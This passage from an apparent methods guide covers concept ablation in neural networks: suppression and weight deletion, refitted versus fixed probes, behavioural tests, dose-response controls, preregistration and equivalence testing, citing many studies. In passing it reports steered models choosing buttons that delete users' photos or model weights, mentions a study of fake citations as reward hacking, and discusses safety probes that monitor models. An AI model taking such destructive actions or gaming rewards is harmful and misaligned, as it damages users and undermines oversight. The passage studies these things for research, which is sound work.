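The values in the table also come from the networks that Fraser and Wielopolski picked for selectivity. Over all 60 runs of each design, R² was 0.95 ± 0.02 for suppression but 0.86 ± 0.15 for weight deletion with a reserved axis, so the second method is much less dependable than it appears in the table.

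The rule for weight deletion is also less of a prediction than the rule for suppression. Fraser and Wielopolski derived the square of the similarity from the geometry of suppression. For weight deletion with a reserved axis, they observed that the error followed the cube of the similarity and offered a possible explanation. R² doesn't measure the size of the damage, since halving every error would leave it unchanged, so the predictions of 1/4 and 1/3 are a useful second check.

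### Reserving the axis

In the first design, weight deletion destroyed cyan along with red because it removed both ends of the axis. On a plot of error against similarity to red, the cyan colours cluster at zero similarity and high error, which is why R² fell to 0.37.

An earlier attempt protected cyan but not several other colours. *Experiment 2.8* used a penalty to push all colours away from the point opposite red, which was meant to leave other colours mostly unaffected when the axis was deleted. The far end of the axis emptied, but various pinks, greys and greens ended up on red's side. Deleting the axis raised the median error from 0.00001 to 0.044. The error was low for cyan, as intended, but moderate for yellow, magenta and colours of medium brightness or saturation. Testing only red and cyan would have made this deletion look selective.

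The successful design pushes every colour away from the axis in both directions. This pressure is strong early in training and then fades, while the labelled examples pull red back into the cleared space. The activations also have a fifth dimension, which gives the other colours more room. Fraser has since found that runs differed widely because the deleted colour had no defined replacement. *Concept control in transformers with sparse concept anchoring*, the project's funding page on Manifund, reports that specifying a colour to replace red solved the problem.

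The approach also works for a concept that needs more than one direction. Fraser and Wielopolski trained a network to confine vivid colours to two axes, where the hues formed a circle, and then suppressed both axes. The error rose by 0.14 to 0.26 for red, lime, cyan and purple, and by 0.00 for black, grey and white. The network lost hue but largely kept brightness, as expected if the two axes held only hue.

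### Damage without lost information

These experiments provide good evidence about collateral damage, but they don't show that the concept was removed. Fraser and Wielopolski measured the error of the original decoder, which is in effect a fixed probe. A retrained decoder could do much better after suppression, because the suppressed activations still contain all the information about red.

After suppression, the length of an activation still encodes the information that was removed. Every activation starts with length 1, and suppression shortens an activation with a positive cosine c with red to √(1 − c²). A length of 0.8, for example, implies a cosine of 0.6, which is enough to restore the missing component. Activations more than 90 degrees from red don't change, and their negative values along the red axis identify them. Every original activation can therefore be reconstructed exactly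 from the suppressed one. This makes suppression in this network a pure case of read-out disruption, even though it ruins the network's reconstruction of red.

A linear probe can't compute an activation's length, so a refitted one might still fail even though the length contains the information. Ordinary two-sided ablation does destroy the sign of the deleted component, because the length gives only its size, so pure red and a colour exactly opposite it would both become (0, 0, 0, 0).

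Weight deletion hides red more thoroughly because the network rescales every activation back to length 1 afterwards. But Fraser and Wielopolski warn that unusually small values before this rescaling could reveal which inputs the deletion affected. They leave open whether an attacker could use this to recover the concept.

### Red in a small transformer

By September 2026, Fraser had extended the method to small transformers trained on equations such as "red + blue = purple". The vocabulary had 216 colours, and the activations had 64 dimensions and were again scaled to length 1. Fraser aimed to anchor red to the first dimension throughout the model's layers. About 0.12 per cent of the training equations had a label. The labels applied to whole equations, not individual words, so the penalty concentrated on the positions already closest to the anchor to pick out the relevant word.

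In the first version, all the colours drifted towards red's direction, so deleting that direction would presumably have harmed all of them. Adding a penalty that reserved the dimension restored the separation. Red then aligned with the anchor, colours with less red aligned less, and colours without red stayed nearly at right angles to it. The anchored models' accuracy on equations was within 0.02 of an ordinary model's. Linear probes could still decode colours' red, green and blue values about as well as before, although that comparison was noisy.

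Fraser predicted that projecting out the anchored direction, or deleting the related weights, would reduce accuracy to near-random on equations that involve red and leave it unchanged on the others. This had not been tested as of the last report. Manifund lists the deletion as part of the project's next stage, which is also meant to check whether the damage scales as it did in the colour networks. Fraser set the hypotheses and pass conditions for the six anchoring experiments before running them, and several of the hypotheses failed, which makes the reported successes more credible.

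The target probe has to distinguish red from other colours, rather than predict a colour's red value. White has as high a red value as pure red, but it isn't a red colour, so its representation should lie nearly at right angles to the anchor. The model must therefore store white's red value in other dimensions. A probe for the red value could remain almost as accurate after the deletion, and a researcher who used it as the target probe would wrongly conclude that the deletion had failed.

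Unlike the colour networks, a transformer also has routes around the deletion. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* raises the possibility that a model could bypass it through the connections that carry activations past each layer, or through attention to the word where the concept first appears. For example, if Fraser deleted red only at the equals sign, a later layer could still attend to the word "red". If accuracy then stayed high, that would show that the deletion was incomplete, not that the model could mix colours without representing them.

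### Known concepts in an unknown place

An older experiment used concepts that were known exactly but had no reserved location. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) generated images of simple shapes in 18 classes. Each class had 1,000 training images and combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two outlines (clean or fuzzy). They tested five image models, three pretrained on other data and two trained only on these images.

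Lovering and Pavlick's ablation test either passes or fails, like a software test. It passes if, after the researcher deletes one concept from an image's representation, a probe can no longer detect that concept but probes for the image's other two concepts still succeed. To see whether the results held for new combinations, they trained the probes and the deletion on some of the classes and evaluated them on the rest. Probe results are accuracies rather than yes-or-no answers, so the test needs a cutoff, which is always partly arbitrary.

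The models passed this test because deleting one concept made it undetectable by this standard and left the others readable. But they failed a further test of whether the deleted concept affected their predictions. After the deletion, a classifier that named the 18 classes from the same representation should have been unable to distinguish classes that differed only in the deleted concept.

Each class is a known combination of shape, outline and layout, which determines the best possible accuracy after one of these concepts is deleted. Without the layout, an image of a given shape and outline could belong to any of three classes, so the best possible accuracy is 33 per cent. Without the outline, it is 50 per cent. A fall to 5.6 per cent, or one in 18, would suggest that the deletion had damaged the other concepts too, or had left the representation in a form the classifier couldn't use. Accuracy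 well above 33 per cent after deleting the layout would show that information about the layout survived, because the classifier receives only the altered representation.

*Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms*, a later study of the same images, also found that a concept survived ablation in one pretrained model. Deleting one direction with INLP made probes for the target concept less accurate, while probes for the other concepts stayed accurate. But the classifier still classified the images well. The study attributes this to redundant pathways, meaning the network holds the concept in several places.

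A simpler explanation is that deleting one direction was not enough. Layout and shape each have three values, so erasing either one usually requires deleting two directions. This would also explain why some values, such as ovals, were harder to remove. Lovering and Pavlick likewise used only the first round of INLP, so their models may have failed the second test because the deletion was incomplete.

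In the later study, deleting more directions with INLP damaged all the concepts. RLACE was more successful when it could delete several directions. The classifier's accuracy then fell along with the probes', although deleting 15 or more directions made the results worse.

### What carries over to ordinary language models

Even in a network that represented only colours, cyan occupied the opposite end of red's axis until training prevented it. A language model has to fit far more concepts into overlapping directions, so the team should expect other concepts to share its harmfulness direction. The selective deletions in the colour networks show that training can reserve a direction for one concept, but they are not evidence that a direction found after training is equally exclusive.

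Finding the whole concept is also harder without an anchor. If a model stores harmfulness in several directions, a search after training may miss some of them, and deleting only those it finds may change little. In the colour networks, an activation for pure red lies entirely on the red axis, so it cannot hold a second copy in another direction. In a transformer, another token can hold a second copy, so even for an anchored concept, a probe has to be refitted at every position that later layers can read.

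The numerical predictions don't transfer, because they depend on activations of fixed length and on a decoder whose fallback is easy to guess. Fraser and Wielopolski also acknowledge that similarity in language depends on context and that labels are often subjective. Everyone can agree that orange is closer to red than lime is, but team members may disagree about whether a battle report is closer to harmfulness than a tax question about smuggled goods.

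The procedure transfers. The team can still predict off-target losses from cosines before deleting anything. It can also apply the logic of the 18 classes by writing pairs of prompts that differ only in harmfulness and asking the model a question whose answer depends on that difference. If the model still answers correctly after the ablation, the information must have survived somewhere, even though the 18 probes failed.

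## What the ablated model does: behaviour compared with probes

A model's output shows what the model does with its activations, but a probe can also read information from them that the output doesn't depend on. For example, a model that is counting the words in a film review may also represent whether the review is positive, but deleting that information shouldn't change the count.

The team in the 20-probe case could test several behaviours, such as whether the model still refuses harmful requests or whether it can correctly say that a request is harmful. These two tests can give different results, because a model can recognise a harmful request and comply anyway. If the ablated model labels requests correctly but no longer refuses the harmful ones, it has kept the concept and lost something that connects the concept to refusal.

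### Four combinations

Refitted probes for the concept can fall or hold, and so can the behaviour, which gives four combinations. Each has more than one explanation.

| Refitted probes | Behaviour | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Falls | The model needed the concept and lost it, or the deletion broke the model |
| Fall | Holds | The task doesn't need the concept, the model uses a form of it that the probes can't read, or the behavioural test is too coarse |
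| Hold | Falls | Later layers relied on the deleted component, or the deletion damaged something else that the task needs |
| Hold | Holds | The deletion missed most of the concept, or later layers rebuilt it |

A joint fall in probe accuracy and task performance doesn't prove that the model used the concept. A broken model would show the same result, so the team still needs its off-target panel. Jiang's larger deletions produced a joint fall on the parity task. Jiang also found the second combination in the small Mamba model, which kept solving the parity task after a refitted probe had dropped to chance.

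### Features for the probe and features for the output

Palit and colleagues lowered a toxicity probe's score without changing the model's next token, and also changed the next token without lowering the score. They approximated part of each layer with sparse features, components each active on only a few inputs. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the probe's score and which to the model's preferred next token. They then deleted the features that appeared only in the probe's trace, only in the output's trace, or in both.

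The table gives the mean probe score in Gemma-2-2B after each deletion, followed by the share of prompts on which the preferred next token changed.

| Concept | Score before | Probe-only features deleted | Output-only features deleted | Shared features deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3, 0% | 101.8, 100% | 36.5, 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1, 0% | 28.7, 100% | 0.6, 30% |
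| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4, 0% | −20.9, 92% | −11.2, 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8, 25% | 41.8, 100% | 2.9, 67% |

The separation between the features the probe uses and those that affect the output is clearest for toxicity and sentiment. It is less clear for truthfulness. Deleting the probe-only features removed less than a third of the truthfulness probe's score, while deleting the shared features removed 93 per cent of it and changed two-thirds of the next tokens. Much of what this probe uses therefore also affects the output. The reasoning result is hard to use because the probe's score was negative on every test prompt before the deletion, so the probe wasn't detecting the concept.

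Part of the contrast comes from how Palit and colleagues sorted the features. They put any feature that contributed substantially to both the probe and the output in the shared set, so the features left in the other two sets were likely to affect only the probe or only the output. The experiment shows that the toxicity probe uses many features that aren't needed to predict the next token, but the results for the shared features suggest that detecting toxicity and choosing a word aren't independent.

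The output-only sets were also larger, with about 347 features against 190 for toxicity and about 539 against 130 for reasoning. No condition deleted random features, so we can't tell how many tokens would have changed after deleting any set of features that size.

Both measurements are coarse. If a deletion lowers the probability of the preferred word from 95 to 73 per cent, the word is still preferred, so the test shows no change. For the probe, Palit and colleagues report the mean score but not the accuracy after deletion. A toxicity score of 41.3 is much lower than 102.5, but the probe may still have classified many of the prompts as toxic.

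In a repeat of the experiment on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, deleting the probe-only features again changed no next tokens for any of the four concepts. The truthfulness result means very little, because a probe that barely detects a concept can't show whether the concept matters to the output. The truthfulness probe was only 55.2 per cent accurate at the chosen layer, its trace contained about 11 probe-only features, and deleting them left its score at 0.11.

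Behaviour can also get worse while probe accuracy stays stable. For example, an edit might barely change the accuracy of a model's truth probes but cause the model to give more false answers. The edit may have affected how the model uses information about truth without removing it. A team that monitored only the probes would miss the increase in false answers.

### Deleting a direction that drives a behaviour

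Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, tested whether a single direction in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct detects a behaviour, whether adding it produces the behaviour and whether deleting it suppresses the behaviour. The model was given 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as drafting a message with an unkind premise. It answered 58 and asked for clarification on the other 42, a response Jalal-Kamali calls a derail.

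A probe that read the activations just before the response began predicted derails with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where chance is 0.5. Some of this accuracy came from the prompts. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on the activations of a much smaller model that had not written any of the responses, probably because the requests that led to derails were more ambiguous.

Jalal-Kamali computed a direction for steering and deletion by subtracting the mean activation for other responses from the mean activation for derails, at layer 40, on half of the requests. On the other half, the derail rate was 40 per cent without steering, 86 per cent with the strongest push along the direction, and zero with the strongest push against it. To delete the direction, Jalal-Kamali projected it out at all 80 layers, then swapped the two halves and repeated the experiment. A panel of six language models classified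 the responses.

| Requests tested | Derails, no deletion | Derails, fitted direction deleted | Derails, random direction deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Other 50 | 23 | 5 | 23 |

In the first group, 14 requests stopped producing derails and 2 started. In the other group, 18 stopped and none started. The directions from the two halves had a cosine of 0.82, so they were largely the same.

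Deleting the random direction affected the output, changing the wording of 42 responses in the first group and 44 in the other, but it hardly changed the number of derails. It was still a weak control, as single random directions usually are, and even a tiny change to the activations can alter one word and, as a result, the rest of the response.

The comparison is good evidence that the direction affects derails more than an arbitrary direction does, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. If it represents ambiguity, the ablated model may also ask fewer questions when a request is truly unclear, which would be collateral damage. Jalal-Kamali could test this with ambiguous requests that involve no conflict of values. It's also uncertain whether the ablated activations still predict derails. If a refitted probe could predict derails from them, that would suggest that the model still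 distinguishes the two kinds of request but acts on the distinction less often.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured side effects as well as the target behaviour, which is the tendency for one of a language model's answers to influence the next. Armstrong made 22 models answer yes or no to a question such as "Is chess a sport?", then asked a different question about the same subject. Armstrong measured how far the first answer shifted the log-odds of "yes" on the second question, because log-odds can show changes too small to alter the answer.

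For each model, Armstrong computed one direction from the difference between activations after "yes" and after "no", averaged over many questions. Mean-ablating this direction across a range of layers left at most 17 per cent of the shift in every model. Deleting a random direction left 75 to 106 per cent of it in the 19 models trained to follow instructions.

The damage to other abilities depended heavily on which tokens the deletion covered. When it covered every token, Gemma-2-27B's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, rose by 1,440 per cent. When Armstrong left the first token alone, perplexity rose by only 10 per cent. Many transformers direct much of their attention to the first token, whose activations can be extremely large and act as a fixed offset for later processing. Most of the harm in Gemma therefore came from disturbing this offset rather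 than from losing the influence of earlier answers.

When the deletion skipped the first token, at most 14 per cent of the shift remained in the instruction-trained models, and perplexity rose by no more than 1.3 per cent in 18 of the 19. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 3.5 points. In 16 of the 19 models, at least 90 per cent of answers to questions asked on their own stayed the same, but the deletion shifted such answers in two Qwen3 models. The team in the 20-probe case could also repeat its deletion without the first token. If the harmfulness probes still fail but the off-target losses disappear, those losses were unrelated to harmfulness.

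Armstrong's results also show that the same direction can have opposite effects on behaviour. In the three base models, which had no instruction training, a fixed step along the direction pushed the second answer the opposite way for at most 21 per cent of questions. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, it did so for 96 per cent. In that model, changing only the system prompt reversed the sign of the circuit that reads the direction. A probe for the first answer could therefore perform equally well under two prompts while the model used that answer in opposite ways. If the team tests behaviour under only one system prompt, it can't assume the deletion will have the same effect under another.

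### When any damage counts as success

A target behaviour can disappear because the model has lost most of its abilities. For example, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) switched off selected attention heads until a model's version of the Cinderella story, or its instructions for making a sandwich, resembled the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury. Broca's aphasia produces short, fragmented speech, while Wernicke's aphasia produces fluent speech with little meaning. A classifier trained on patients' transcripts decided whether each answer matched the intended type. The experiments found 54 successful lesions, or sets of switched-off heads, across 11 models.

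The study also computed a direction for each type of aphasia by subtracting the mean activation on healthy speakers' transcripts from the mean on patients' transcripts. Adding these directions to seven intact models had fairly specific effects. On prompts not used to choose the settings, at least one of two experts labelled 44 of the 76 answers steered towards Broca's aphasia as Broca-like, but only 13 of the 77 steered towards Wernicke's.

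Deleting the directions was much less specific. Deleting each lesion's own direction from the lesioned model undid 53 of the 54 lesions, in the sense that the answer no longer matched the intended type. But deleting random directions undid almost as many.

| Test | Own direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, 54 lesions undone | 53 | 51, 50 and 50 |
| Smaller test, 9 lesions undone | 9 | 8 by at least one of three, 6 by all three |
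| Fluent answers among lesions undone in the main test | 18 of 53 | 111 of 151 |

In the smaller test, which used lesions from a different search method, deleting the fitted direction undid all nine lesions. At least one random deletion also undid eight of them, so this result is not strong evidence.

The deletions also didn't restore normal speech. The classifier labelled 52 of the 53 answers in the main test as garbled machine text and none as healthy speech. The classifier overstates the damage somewhat, because it gave the same label to the intact models' answers for 13 of the 54 lesions. But a separate check, based on loops and the number of dictionary words, still rated 35 of the 53 answers as not fluent.

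Deleting the directions harmed intact models too. It changed the answer in all 54 comparisons, and 20 of the new answers failed the fluency check. In three cases, the deletion caused the symptom it was supposed to remove. For Qwen3.5-9B on the sandwich task, the classifier's probability of aphasia rose from 0.006 to 0.848.

Ablating each lesion's own direction may have done more damage because it removed more of each activation, but the study did not record how much was removed. Another test, which pushed the lesioned models away from aphasia at a single layer, did match the size of the intervention. By the usual measure of success, pushes along the lesion's own direction undid the lesion 95 per cent of the time, and random pushes of equal size did so 91 per cent of the time. The models gave fluent answers that the classifier accepted as healthy speech after 9.7 per cent of the pushes along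 the own direction and 5.2 per cent of the random ones. The fitted directions therefore have some specific effect, but it is small and the usual measure hides it.

The harmfulness team would make the same mistake if it counted every response that doesn't comply with a harmful request as a refusal, because gibberish would then count as safe behaviour. The team should instead score responses to both harmful and harmless requests as compliant, refusing or broken.

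### Dose-response and matched-performance controls

General damage can also lower probe accuracy and behavioural performance together. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) zeroed about 1 per cent of a language model's weights, chosen because they were important for English, Chinese and French. Probes for sentence length and grammatical structure then did worse in all three languages. The model's activations also became worse at predicting the brain activity of people listening to a story, and the correlation between predicted and measured activity fell by 60 per cent on average across six models.

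In Qwen2.5-7B, however, perplexity rose from 6.75 to 3,792,672.75. Guessing uniformly among Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 150,000, so the lesioned model predicted text far worse than uniform guessing would. Almost any probe would probably perform worse on such a model. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the fall in brain prediction could partly reflect this breakdown. They argue that their comparison with randomly chosen weights, and the concentration of the losses in language areas of the brain, make it less likely that general breakdown explains the whole fall, but they accept that neither settles the question.

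Their lesions to weights that mattered mainly for one language are easier to interpret. These lesions left the models' overall function largely intact, and in the example they show, each one weakened predictions of brain activity most for native speakers of the matching language. The three lesions act as controls for one another, since general damage would be expected to affect all three groups of speakers similarly.

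For the larger lesion, Cui and colleagues propose two further controls. One is a dose-response test, which varies how much the researcher removes. If removing a little reduces the target behaviour while perplexity barely changes, general breakage is a poor explanation. Breakage is the more likely explanation if the behaviour declines only after perplexity has started to rise.

With a single direction, the team can vary the dose by deleting only a fraction λ of the component:

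h' = h − λ(h·d)d

This works for behaviour but not for refitted probes. For any λ below 1, the activation keeps a shrunken component along d, and a new probe can compensate by giving that component more weight, ten times as much at λ = 0.9. A refitted linear probe without a penalty on large weights can therefore do exactly as well as the original until λ reaches 1, when the component disappears. Later layers can't compensate because their weights are fixed, so behaviour may decline gradually.

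Fixed probes also decline gradually if they only partly overlap with d. In the first worked example in the geometry section, a probe whose cosine with d is 0.64 has 90 per cent accuracy before deletion. Its accuracy falls to 78 per cent when half of the component is removed, 66 per cent when three-quarters is removed and 50 per cent when all of it is removed. No information is lost until the last step, although the smooth decline looks like gradual removal of the concept. For refitted probes, the dose has to be the number of directions deleted rather than the fraction of one component removed.

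A matched-performance control holds general damage constant and varies what researchers remove. Suppose deleting a concept raises perplexity from 8 to 10 and lowers the model's accuracy at labelling harmful requests from 90 to 55 per cent. The researchers then delete random directions from the original model until its perplexity also reaches 10. If accuracy falls only to 87 per cent, general damage of that size explains little of the loss. If accuracy falls to 58 per cent, general damage explains nearly all of the loss.

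This is a harder test than deleting one random direction, because it compares the team's deletion with another that does visible harm. But two models can have the same perplexity on ordinary text and different kinds of damage, so the team should also match performance on a task closer to the target, such as labelling requests by topic. If the models have collapsed, with perplexities in the millions, comparing them can't reveal much about any concept, so the team has to ablate less first.

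### When there is nothing to suppress

An ablation can only suppress a behaviour that the model shows beforehand. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a pain direction that passes other tests, although ordinary models show almost none of the corresponding behaviour. They computed the direction in each of 25 models by comparing sentences about painful situations with controls, such as sentences about fear or about things going badly in the world. On freely worded sentences, the direction separated pain from the controls with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.93 in every model.

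Adding the direction had a large effect on behaviour. In one task, models chose between two buttons, and some buttons deleted the user's photos, another model's weights or the model's own weights. Tagliabue and colleagues found that steered or fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models chose the harmful buttons in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 per cent for unsteered models. Random directions of the same length produced far fewer harmful choices.

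Deleting the pain direction from an unsteered model is a much weaker test. If the deletion changes nothing in 24 of the 25 models, the direction may play no part in their behaviour, or they may have made too few harmful choices beforehand for a reduction to show. A model that makes harmful choices in 5 per cent of trials would make none in about 8 per cent of 50-trial runs even without the deletion, so complete suppression would be hard to distinguish from chance. Jalal-Kamali's experiment could detect a reduction because the model derailed on more than 40 per cent of requests before the deletion.

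Steering the model first and then deleting the same direction doesn't solve the problem. If v is the unit vector for pain and the researcher adds αv to the activation, deleting v gives

(h + αv) − ((h + αv)·v)v = h − (h·v)v

Deleting v also removes the added vector, so the result is the same as deleting v from the unsteered model. If the deletion comes immediately after the addition, a return to harmless choices would follow from the algebra, whatever role the direction normally plays.

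A better test would start from prompts that produce the behaviour naturally. Tagliabue and colleagues found that the pain direction responds when a conversation contains harm aimed at the model, but not when the model observes a user's suffering. They could measure how often models express distress in the first kind of conversation, keep only the models that do so regularly, and then delete the direction. They could also use the fine-tuned models, if those make harmful choices without an added vector. In either case, the behaviour would be present before the deletion, so a failure to reduce it would be evidence against the direction's role.

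## Criteria fixed before the experiment

A pre-specified criterion is a numerical rule that assigns a verdict to every possible result, and the team writes it down before seeing any results. This prevents the team from choosing the interpretation that suits its aims. Without such a rule, a team that set out to remove harmfulness will be inclined to call its 18 failed probes concept removal, while a team looking for side effects in a rival's method will be inclined to call the same failures collateral damage.

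Psychologists adopted this practice, known as preregistration, after many published findings failed to replicate. In one large project, 97 per cent of the original studies reported statistically significant results, but only 36 per cent of the replications did. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) argues that experiments on AI agents need it too, because researchers can run them in many defensible ways and each extra run costs very little. To illustrate this, Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Depending on the version, language models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

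Ablation experiments are just as flexible and easy to repeat. If the team can choose among 32 layers, three ways of estimating the direction, zero or mean ablation, and two sets of prompts, it has 384 versions of the experiment to pick from. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how easily such a search can find a positive result, even in a model that has learned nothing. In a BERT model with random weights, some correlations between activations and the sentiment of film reviews were nominally significant, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

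### A count rule that misfires

Suppose the team had decided in advance that if more than five of the 20 probes failed, the deletion had caused collateral damage. The team trained all 20 probes to detect harmfulness, so all 20 should fail if the deletion removes only harmfulness. Under this rule, the team would have to report that complete success as damage. The rule would be reasonable if the probes detected 20 different concepts, because a selective deletion should then break only one or two.

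Reversing the rule doesn't help. If more than 15 failures meant removal, read-out disruption would pass as removal.

The team could have found the fault before the experiment by working out the verdict under each of the four readings in the introduction. The fixed probes fail under all four, so the verdict is always "damage" and the rule can't test any of them. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a related fault in one of its own draft rules, under which no result could have counted against the claim. Its registration also compared a prompt that signalled an expectation of citations with a control prompt of matched length, but gave no interpretation for a larger effect from the control. An exploratory run on one model then produced that result, with odds ratios of 2.79 for the citation prompt and 6.25 for the control. The researchers added the missing case in a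 dated amendment before they had any confirmatory data on the comparison.

Outside reviewers can also catch such faults. *Preregistration and Transparency* describes Registered Reports, a format in which journals judge a study by its methods and planned analysis, not by its results. A reviewer who saw the count rule alongside a list of 20 harmfulness probes would probably have objected.

### After the rule has misfired

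With 18 failures, the team's rule gives the verdict "collateral damage", and the team now sees why that verdict is unreliable. It should take four steps:

1. Report the verdict as written, and explain the fault in the rule.
2. Run the specificity test, with refitted probes for harmfulness and for the off-target concepts.
3. Label any new reading of the results exploratory.
4. Write a corrected rule and apply it to fresh probes.

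*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) shows the value of reporting the original rule even after trying another. The study registered a check to flag fixed monitoring probes damaged by updates to the model they monitor. In one set, the registered cutoff flagged 26 of 27 damaged cases and none of the 3 undamaged ones. A tighter cutoff tried later flagged all 27 damaged cases but also all 3 undamaged ones. The study reports the second result as descriptive because the scores already existed when the researchers planned the comparison. If they had replaced the first cutoff with the second without saying so, readers would have seen a perfect detection rate and might have missed the false alarms.

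A label such as "pre-registered" is only as reliable as the records that support it. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) sorts its analyses into five kinds, from those the researchers predicted in a dated document to those they chose after seeing the data. When the researchers checked their own text, they found they had called one risk "pre-registered" although the sentence describing it first appeared a day after the measurement.

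The fresh probes have to be able to produce a different result. Retraining the same 20 probes on the same prompts would mostly reproduce the first one. The team needs prompts from new sources, kinds of harmful request it hasn't used, and off-target concepts it hasn't tested, all of which are easiest to set aside at the start. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained extra copies of their models from three reserved random seeds and have not evaluated them, so the copies remain available for a blind replication.

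### The case for overriding the rule at once

The team might prefer to discard the faulty verdict immediately. *When and how to deviate from a preregistration* (2024) lists the falsification of an auxiliary hypothesis among the reasons researchers deviate from their plans. The count rule depended on one such hypothesis, that the 20 probes read different things, and the similarity of the probes' weights shows that it was false. The team could have measured that similarity before the deletion, so the correction doesn't depend on the result. A misleading verdict can also do harm if people repeat it without the explanation, for instance by leading others to abandon a deletion that works.

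However, the team looked for a fault only because it disliked the verdict. If three probes had failed, it would have reported "no collateral damage" and probably never examined the rule, although that verdict would have been just as poorly founded. Readers can't easily tell a necessary correction from a convenient one. *Multi-Stage Registration* argues that when and why researchers deviate from a plan may matter more than how far, and that a plan would restrain nobody if researchers could deviate freely and declare it afterwards.

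The stronger consideration is that the fault in the rule doesn't support a different verdict. Because of the fault, the 18 failures don't establish damage, but removal, damage and read-out disruption all remain possible. The team can therefore say immediately that the verdict isn't evidence of damage, but it has no grounds to announce removal.

*Multi-Stage Registration* proposes registering a study in stages, which would have avoided the dilemma here. The team would train its probes and measure how similar they are, then register the rule before deleting the direction.

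### How many probes the panel is worth

A rule based on the number of failed probes in the off-target panel would mislead if the team treated the failures as independent. Suppose each of 20 probes has a 5 per cent chance of failing for a reason unrelated to damage, such as a shifted threshold. More than five will fail in about one experiment in 3,000 if the probes fail independently, but in one experiment in 20 if they always fail together.

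A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlated measurements into an equivalent number of independent ones. If n probes have errors with variance σ² and mean correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The average of m independent errors has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of probes:

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 20 probes with a mean correlation of 0.9, the effective number is 20/18.1, or about 1.1. Adding probes hardly helps, because this number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.1. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), which credits the formula to Kish (1965), notes that it applies to raw errors only if they have equal variances, and otherwise describes the average of standardised errors.

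Researchers have measured this effect in panels of language models that judge other models' answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges with a mean error correlation of only 0.206 were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had the same model rate each item repeatedly. For the model with the highest correlation, increasing the number of ratings from 10 to 20 raised the effective number from 1.116 to 1.123.

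Variety in the panel therefore matters more than size. Five uncorrelated probes have an effective count of five, more than four times that of the 20 harmfulness probes.

The correlation is harder to measure for an ablation than for a panel of judges. The team could measure how correlated the probes' errors were before the deletion or, better, delete the directions of many other concepts and see which probes tend to fail together. Comparing how the deletion changes each probe's score across prompts is less informative. The geometry section showed that deleting d changes a probe's score by −(w·d)(h·d), so at the layer of the deletion, the changes for any two probes that overlap with d are perfectly correlated or anticorrelated, even if the probes are otherwise unrelated.

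An average correlation can also hide a small group. If 18 probes always err together and the other two err together but independently of the 18, the mean correlation is 0.81 and the effective number is 1.2, even though the panel measures two separate things. The two survivors in the 20-probe case could be a small group like this. The team should sort its probes into groups before the deletion and report one result for each group.

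### How to show that a concept survived

To call a deletion selective, the team has to show that off-target concepts survived. The usual significance test can't show this, because it only tests whether the data rule out a change of exactly zero. With a small test set, the data may not rule that out even when the loss is large.

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that there is a change large enough to matter. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, the smallest change that would matter, and tests whether the data rule out any change that large. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual procedure of two one-sided tests, one against a loss as large as the margin and one against an equally large gain. At the 5 per cent level, both tests succeed if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the margin.

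Suppose the team tests its violence probe on 200 prompts before and after the deletion. The probe's answers change from right to wrong on 14 prompts and from wrong to right on 8, so accuracy falls by 3 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval runs from a gain of 1.6 points to a loss of 7.6. Because this includes zero, a significance test would find no effect. But the 90 per cent interval extends to a loss of 6.8 points, so an equivalence test with a margin of 5 points would not establish that the change is within 5 points, and the team can't tell from these data whether the concept survived.

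With 2,000 prompts and the same rates, the 90 per cent interval for the loss is 1.8 to 4.2 points, so accuracy has clearly changed, but by less than the margin. Lakens treats testing for a difference and testing for equivalence as separate questions, so a change can be statistically significant and still small enough to count as equivalent.

The number of prompts needed depends on how often the probe's answers switch between right and wrong. If q is the share of prompts that switch and m is the margin, an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence when the true change is zero requires about

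n = (1.64 + 1.28)² · q/m²

With q = 0.11 and m = 0.05, this comes to about 380 prompts. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, uses 0.84 instead of 1.28 and also describes the result as 80 per cent power. With 0.84, each one-sided test has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, but the chance that both succeed is only 60 per cent. If the team cares only about losses, it needs a single test, so 0.84 is correct and about 270 prompts are enough.

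If accuracy really falls by 3 points, the test has to distinguish a loss of 3 points from a loss of 5, which takes about six times as many prompts as distinguishing no loss from a loss of 5. A larger panel also requires more prompts per probe. If the team requires ten independent off-target probes to pass and each has an 80 per cent chance of passing, all ten will pass only 11 per cent of the time, even if the deletion harmed nothing. Using about 680 prompts per probe would raise the chance that all ten pass to 80 per cent.

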